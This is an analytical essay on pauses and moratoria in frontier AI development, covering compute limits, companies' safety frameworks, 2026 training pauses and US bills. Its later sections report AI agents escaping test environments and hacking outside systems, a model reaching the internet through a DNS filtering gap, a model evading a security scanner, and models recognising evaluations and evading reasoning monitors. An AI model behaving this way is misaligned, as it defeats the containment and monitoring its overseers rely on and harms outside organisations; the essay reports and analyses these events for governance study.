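Suppose regulators fear a model that would take 10²⁶ operations to train, and set the limit at 10²⁵ to leave a wide margin. If the number of operations needed halves every eight months, the model would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years. After about 27 months it would fit under the limit, and anyone could legally train it. The halving time could be anywhere from five to fourteen months, so the margin could last between about 17 and 47 months. A halt might slow this progress by leaving researchers less computing power for experiments,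 but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. The AI Act has a similar arrangement. It imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that number without new legislation. The panel could run a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever a model matched an earlier one with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would not use tests of dangerous capabilities to trigger the halt itself, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of.

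A lower limit covers more companies and universities, and smaller training runs are harder to detect. Aguirre notes that a developer can save much computation by starting from an existing model, so a sensible rule would have to count the operations used to train the older model too. He would also cap how fast a finished model may run. The panel that sets these numbers largely determines what the halt covers, so choosing its members is as political as choosing the judge.

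### The two kinds of halt compared

| | Use moratorium on facial recognition | Development moratorium on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the act | Street cameras are visible, database searches are not | Huge data centres are visible, research on algorithms is not |
| Number of actors | Thousands of police forces, shops and schools | A few companies at first, more as training gets cheaper |
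| Evidence of harm | Wrongful arrests and measured error rates | Some tests and incidents, but mainly forecasts |
| Cost of waiting | Police miss some suspects and missing people | Everyone waits longer for possible medical and economic gains |
| Reversibility | Police can switch off a system, though not undo an arrest | Nobody can recall copied weights |
| Who bears the risk | People the cameras scan, especially minorities | Potentially everyone, including people with no say |

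A halt on training would be easier to enforce than a halt on police facial recognition, at least at first, because inspectors would have to check a few enormous data centres rather than every police computer that can search a photograph. But advocates of a halt on training have less evidence to offer. Robert Williams could describe his wrongful arrest, whereas the worst harms that FLI fears have never happened. If they did happen, it might be too late for a moratorium, which is the main reason to act on weaker evidence than a legislature would usually want.

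A signatory of the 2025 statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen people's lives, then each year of delay means that some people now alive will die before they can benefit. Carlsmith puts the annual death rate at about 0.75%, or 60 million people out of 8 billion. On the simplest version of the argument, another year's delay benefits people now alive only if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Suppose the first year of a halt lowers the risk from 20% to 17%, and the fifth lowers it from 10% to 9.5%. By this test, the first year of delay is worthwhile but the fifth is not, even though the remaining risk is still very high.

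Bostrom concludes that people alive today should want a pause of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations. For them, the relevant danger of delay is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime, which he puts at roughly 0.1% a year. By that standard, the fifth year of a pause is worthwhile too. Both calculations depend on how quickly the risk from AI is falling, so Carlsmith warns against requiring near-certainty before a pause can end. A condition such as "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" could keep a pause in place long after further delay had stopped helping.

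### Would competitors catch up?

In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023), Spinellis objected that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI and gave other companies time to catch up, including some whose staff had signed it. FLI replied that six months was too short to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The point about six months does not help defend the 2025 statement, because a halt that waits for scientific consensus could last for decades.

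The objection is strongest between countries. Many people assume that each country will race whatever the other does. Carlsmith disagrees, and gives an example with two rivals:

- If the first country builds superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 50%.
- If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60%.
- If both hold back, the chance eventually falls to 10%.

A country that expects its rival to race should race too, because this lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and leaves the country in a better position if humanity survives. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth any advantage. Both countries can therefore have good reason to stop if each trusts the other to stop too. Some company leaders have expressed similar views. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies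 and countries were pausing, according to *Section by Section*, a summary of a US bill.

The example fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, since it would race regardless. Trust is also hard to establish, because one country might be able to check that another has built no new data centres, but a small team working on better algorithms is much easier to hide. At the eight-month rate, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could still enforce a halt for at least a few years, but he doubts one could last for decades.

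Enforcing a pause has its own dangers. Carlsmith observes that detecting every secret research project would require a frightening amount of surveillance, and he worries that an international halt would concentrate control over AI in one government or joint project. A democracy that paused could also lose its lead to an authoritarian rival. Replying to the post *AI pause will likely backfire*, a commenter called fears of a world dictatorship exaggerated, because governments have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating one. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear inspectors look for uranium and reactors, while enforcing an AI pause could require monitoring programmers' ideas.

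### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

Computer chips would keep improving during a halt on training. When the halt ended, companies could start using the improved chips all at once and produce a sudden leap in capability, leaving society less time to adapt than if development had never stopped. People in the field call this an overhang.

AI Impacts points out that this would require two things. The limit must end suddenly or companies must evade it, and they must then be able to recover most of the progress they missed. After a two-year halt, a company might leap to where it would have been anyway, or it might continue at the old pace and stay two years behind. The outcome would probably be somewhere in between. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next one, so a company that has skipped several model sizes will probably waste some of its computing power. It will also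 have missed the revenue and the AI research tools that newer models would have brought.

Drafters can reduce the danger by raising the limit gradually, or by allowing larger runs once auditors have checked them. The 2025 statement does neither, because a single finding of consensus and public support would lift the prohibition for everyone. A quota on chip production would also help, since fewer chips would pile up. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production limits, among other measures, although these would also make chips scarcer for harmless uses.

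### Does safety research need newer models?

Some opponents of a pause expect safety research to stagnate without new models, because researchers would have fewer chances to test their theories on the systems that matter. This concern has some merit, since a method that controls a weak model may fail on a stronger one. But the 2023 letter left existing models available and called for laboratories to focus on making them safer and easier to understand. Outside researchers could also learn much from powerful models that companies had trained but not released.

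The answer depends partly on who would do the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate a worldwide ban, think today's humans are not clever enough to make superintelligence safe, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, which is longer than he thinks a halt would last. He would rather have AI systems do much of the safety research, so his version of a halt has to leave researchers with capable models and the chips to run them. But models that are better at research would also be more useful to anyone who wanted to break the halt.

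### Did the letter ignore existing harms?

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. Gebru had also co-written *Gender Shades*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and companies deploying it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including labels for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

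In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and that ignoring current harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. According to FLI's FAQ, the organisation had supported work on present harms, including the AI Act.

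The critics were right that the text mentions propaganda and lost jobs but not discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers who label training data. A pause on larger models would also not have helped a person wrongly arrested because of software the police already had. But these gaps show only that the proposal was incomplete, because a government can both limit training and regulate facial recognition.

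The two goals conflict mainly if they compete for the same political attention, and one vote suggests they don't have to. In June 2023, less than three months after the letter, the European Parliament voted for its strictest position on live facial recognition and, in the same text, proposed new duties for companies that build general-purpose models.

### Permission to resume

Carlsmith thinks advocates rely too much on the idea of a single pause in which researchers solve the safety problem once and for all. He prefers a series of checks. Before each dangerous step, a company would give a regulator a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe enough, and could not proceed without approval. This arrangement is familiar within one country, where aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any. The regulator would need to see trade secrets but would not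 compete with the companies it inspected.

Carlsmith sees no obvious neutral inspector between hostile countries. To prove that its next model was safe, the United States might have to show an international body how the model worked, and it would assume that any Chinese staff were passing the details home, where a secret project could use them. The two governments could share everything, but the leader would lose its advantage. They could also stop completely with no plans to resume, which is simpler to police but, in his view, harder to get governments to accept.

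He still wants governments and companies to build the means to stop, because unrestrained development might be fatal and he thinks a halt of even a few years could make a large difference. But he rejects some advocates' view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. If a halt is likely to fail eventually, someone needs to learn how to make the next model safe before then.

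## Developers' own promises to pause and the evidence they rest on, 2023 to 2026

No major laboratory stopped training when the Future of Life Institute asked in 2023, but several soon promised to stop under conditions they set themselves. Anthropic published the first such promise that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies, now usually called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

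### How a framework works

A framework is a conditional moratorium that stays dormant until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. The usual version has four steps.

1. The company defines a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Staff run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out how close it is to the threshold. They cannot let it build a real weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as expert-written questions and simulated tasks.
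3. A model at or near the threshold needs certain safeguards. For weapons, these include filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model's weights.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops. Some clauses stop only the model's release, while others also stop its training.

The condition for ending a pause is mostly a technical demonstration of safety, and the company itself judges whether it has met that condition, much as Microsoft did with its 2020 pause on sales to police. Enforcement depends mainly on reputation. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework therefore exposes a company to less legal risk than a precise one.

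Unlike the halt proposed in 2023, a company's framework applies only to that company. Concern that rivals could carry on shaped many of the later revisions.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2026

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

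The October 2024 version kept the commitment but loosened the tests behind it. Anthropic dropped a required sixfold margin between the models it tested and the level it considered dangerous, and it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company but made a breach harder to spot, because outsiders can check a test score more easily than an argument. In May 2025, eight days before activating its next security standard for the first time, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees.

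In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains two commitments to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Suppose Anthropic is about to train one and cannot make a strong case that it is safe:

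- If no rival will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make the case, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every rival at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If one rival is close behind and careless, Anthropic makes no promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause.

People who fear a race worry most about the last situation. Oddly, the first commitment also lets the delay end when a competitor catches up, even if no one has learned anything new about safety.

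Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the others will lose the ability to do useful safety research. The argument is serious, but every company can make it about its competitors, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. Both accounts can be true. Outsiders relied on a promise that Anthropic could amend, as Virginia's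 legislature amended its halt on facial recognition.

Anthropic gave up its duty to stop but strengthened other parts of the policy. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, and must obtain outside review of some reports on highly capable models. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the evidence is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by citing risks that other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with power to appoint directors, must also approve.

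### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Staff were to score each model's risk in several categories as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, welcomed the separate thresholds for release and further training.

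The April 2025 revision kept only the two upper levels. At the critical level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified safeguards strict enough for such a model. OpenAI could also relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI publicly disclosed that it had done so. The *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad that it had updated the document at all.

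In Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put release or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In the February 2025 version, the company's response "may" include a hold, and its adoption of the whole framework may depend on whether other companies do the same. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments, which earlier versions had mostly left out.

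| Developer | First clause | Later clause | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | 2026: delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Chief executive and safety officer, sometimes the board and trust |
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development while remaining risk is critical | 2025: halt at the critical level until OpenAI specifies suitable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
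| Google DeepMind | 2024: hold release or development, or take other protective steps | 2025: may hold release or development | Internal councils |

### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their ideal framework, a company states the maximum risk it will accept, sets measurable indicators of danger and protection, and commits to pausing if it cannot reach the required protection.

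The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, two months before it withdrew its unconditional promise, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Most companies described pausing in phrases such as "may consider" and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a definition, a reader cannot predict what would trigger a pause or tell afterwards whether a company should have paused. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

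The grades measure what companies wrote, using criteria that SaferAI helped devise. They do not predict companies' conduct very well. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 without citing any clause that required it to.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the agents set up a message board and broke out to the internet, where 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

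On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) stresses that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told her that many signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

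The statement was therefore a request for the means to carry out a moratorium. It did not specify what the moratorium would cover, what conditions would end it, or who would decide whether they had been met. But a pause would stop the signatories' own work, unlike that of most people who signed the 2023 letter.

### OpenAI's August pause

Three weeks later OpenAI announced a pause of its own. On 7 August it had decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. According to Nolan, some outside experts already thought the Hugging Face attack had reached that level.

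According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and so did many tasks involving Astra, until staff could move them to more secure systems. Smaller runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

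The two parts of this halt had different conditions for restarting. Astra's tasks could restart when they met a list of security requirements, which an engineer can check. The largest run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models behave as OpenAI intends. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough or name anyone outside the company to judge it.

On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the critical threshold, OpenAI's highest danger level, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI was describing how customers would use Astra 25 days after suspecting that the model was at this level. The company itself wrote the extra safeguards and decided that they were adequate.

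Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by late September, Anthropic had admitted that its agents, too, had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

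### Amodei's essay

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that development should continue, but slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. According to Perez, its main proposals were to embed outside evaluators in the companies and to hold coordinated checkpoints as models gain new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI endorsed the essay the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators.

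Agreement among rivals would remove the main excuse for continuing, but it is legally risky because competitors who jointly restrict output can look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that the executives' calls helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit before the month ended. Volker Türk, Bachelet's successor as UN human-rights chief, welcomed the proposal but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". In an open letter described in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he argued that no company should decide alone which risks everyone else must accept.

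### The September pause

Eight days after the essay, another OpenAI model escaped. Researchers had given it a search task and an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to consult a public chatbot. According to TechSpot, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that such an alert was false. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the earlier security upgrades were insufficient.

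OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Before restarting, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which friendly attackers try to break the system. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes both conditions from the incident report. OpenAI would not resume training the model that escaped and planned to start a new run in its place.

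OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company announced only on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, said the company had used its strongest models as attackers and that they had found further routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines. By November, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

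This was a real conditional moratorium on development, and in some respects a good one. Its scope was clear, it would have continued if nobody acted, and people could test whether its conditions had been met. OpenAI also paused without any promise that rivals would stop, which weakens the claim that competition prevents any company from pausing alone, although eleven days gave rivals little time to gain ground.

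But OpenAI alone decided when the evidence was good enough, and for three weeks the public did not know that the work had restarted. On 16 November, more than six weeks after the pause ended, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the outside evaluators Altman had promised were beginning work: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

### What a safety case has to prove

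Carlsmith wants AI companies to submit a safety case before each dangerous step. A safety case starts from a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each, so that a critic can find the weakest point. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate over using them for frontier AI as still young.

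*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes several arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The simplest, called inability, is that tests show the model cannot cause a catastrophe even if it or its user tries. This argument stops working as models improve. After OpenAI rated Astra critical for cyberattacks, it could not claim that the model was too weak to be dangerous in that field. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards would contain the model, or that the model would not use its abilities to do serious harm.

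In its safety case for the run that led to the September escape, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But detection protects people only if someone then stops the model, and stopping it took two and a half hours. Because OpenAI had written its assumptions down, it could identify exactly which one had failed. That is a good reason to require safety cases even when they turn out to be wrong.

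A week after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November OpenAI had also introduced a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

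### How far tests can be trusted

Any test can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous at random in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would find nothing about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). If users then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 100 times a day. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/*n*, so 1,000 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 in 1,000.

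More testing can reduce this uncertainty, but only if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI learned this after it gave some staff limited access to a model designed for long tasks. The model repeatedly found ways around restrictions, in one case explaining that it was evading a security scanner. OpenAI's usual advance tests had missed these failures, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company suspended access and built new tests from the incidents, which helps with the failures it has already seen.

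A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which the face-matching software used by police does not do. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reported more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such monitoring was already an imperfect check because, as Fortune noted in August, research at Anthropic and elsewhere had shown that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep making a strong case against sabotage, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate testing.

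Developers could rely less on tests if they knew that good training carried over to new situations. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that behaves well in the situations a safety case covers may therefore behave badly in others.

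Because of these limits, tests give stronger evidence for starting a pause than for ending one. If a model helps to design a weapon in a test, that is strong evidence for stopping, but a refusal may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way or that the model recognised the test. This problem affects tests of containment less than tests of character, because attackers can try to break a barrier without knowing the model's motives. The release condition of OpenAI's September pause is therefore easier to verify than the "evidence of alignment" OpenAI wanted in August.

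### What tests and laws can each establish

Somebody has to test whether a filter blocks a particular request or whether a model can escape its test environment, because a statute cannot establish either. If the results are bad, no amount of oversight, consultation or legal redress makes the model safe, and compensation would come too late for irreversible harm.

Tests cannot establish how much danger is acceptable or who should bear it. Even if a perfect measurement showed that a model carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, people would still have to decide whether 1% was too much. It also takes legal authority, not just test results, to force a company to publish bad news or give outsiders access, and to force its competitors to stop at the same time.

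In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials cited a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic protested that the method was narrow and already known, but it trained a filter to block it, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again. The government could stop a company that disagreed, which no safety case can do, and the filter gave it a reason to relent. But Perez notes that officials disclosed no specific security finding, so outsiders had no published standard for judging the decision to halt access or the decision to restore it.

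Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained when operation may resume.

OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an analysis from 1 December 2026. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

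## Who would lift a pause on frontier AI: bills and treaty proposals of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI alone decided when to end its 2026 pauses. Two bills introduced in the US Congress that year would give such decisions to Congress or a new federal department, and researchers have proposed international agreements under which governments would decide jointly. None of these bills or agreements has taken effect, but their terms for ending a pause are specific enough to compare.

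### A halt on building data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, but not from training models in the ones they already have. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any connected site under common ownership that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack or uses liquid cooling. A large supercomputer for physics research could meet the power and cooling test without running any AI.

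The halt would last until Congress had passed laws to "ensure" that:

- federal officials review AI products before release, so that the products are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them
- later data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidy, create union jobs, and need the approval of the communities they affect.

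One of these laws would also have to expressly end the data-centre moratorium, which would prevent disputes over whether Congress had lifted it. In Italy, lawyers can argue over whether a new decree ended the suspension of facial recognition cameras.

The rest of the condition is weaker than it looks, because Congress could lift the moratorium without meeting it. No statute can ensure that AI never threatens humanity's future, but a later statute overrides an earlier one, so a majority that wanted more data centres could end the halt in a single sentence, whatever had happened to electricity bills and union jobs. The list is therefore closer to a statement of what the sponsors want in exchange than to a test that anyone would apply. It is still more informative than the wording quoted that March in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data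 centers*, which required only "comprehensive AI legislation" ensuring Americans' safety and prosperity.

The bill has no fines or prison terms of its own, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. A harsher export clause would require the Secretary of Commerce to block sales of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The United States has no such laws, and probably no other country does, so the clause would cut off most foreign buyers of American AI chips from the first day.

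Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored a companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and its text dated 4 June has the same release clause. The Senate committee that received Sanders's bill in March had taken no further action by June, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* reports that the Trump administration favours rapid expansion of AI.

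### A temporary pause and a permanent ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a more direct measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the sponsors' detailed summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that, so the pause would start well below the level the Future of Life Institute chose in 2023.

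The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

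All of these conditions for ending the pause concern the department, not the technology. Lenient rules would satisfy them as well as strict ones. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar, adds that the department must have a process for reviewing models but does not say who certifies that it is ready. Since the pause continues until then, a president who wanted companies to resume would have good reason to fill the posts quickly and publish lenient rules, while one who liked the pause could leave some posts empty. Even officials willing to meet the conditions can be slow, as the 38-month pause on gain-of-function research showed.

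The ban on superintelligence has no release condition, so only another act of Congress could lift it. Its definition seems to have changed during September. Sanders and Casar's summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The introduced text, as Stan describes it, covers AI that beats people in most domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Dropping "match" would make a large difference, because AI that only equals human performance would no longer meet the performance test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

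A separate clause might ban today's models anyway. It prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, and modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves said current models can automate research and circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, another ability on the list.

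If that is right, the release clause would have little effect. Even if the department opened on time with excellent rules, it would have hardly any frontier models to charter, because the other clause would still make them illegal. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he and Sanders want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they may expect companies to remove the listed traits. But nobody has shown how to remove a model's ability to deceive, or how to prove it is gone.

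Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court dissolves the firm. Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless conduct as well as intentional violations. That is a serious problem when the definitions are so loose, because an engineer would have to guess what "greatly" accelerating research means. As an example, Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's use in research. People could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

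### Objections to pausing alone

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has asked Congress for an AI agency since 2023, says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have better ideas about regulation and alignment. But he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

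Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry object to any compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The 1,386 employees who have so far signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise describe companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If China kept its pace, a seven-month pause would use up that lead, and setting up a cabinet department could easily take longer. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls in the meantime, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not either had worked.

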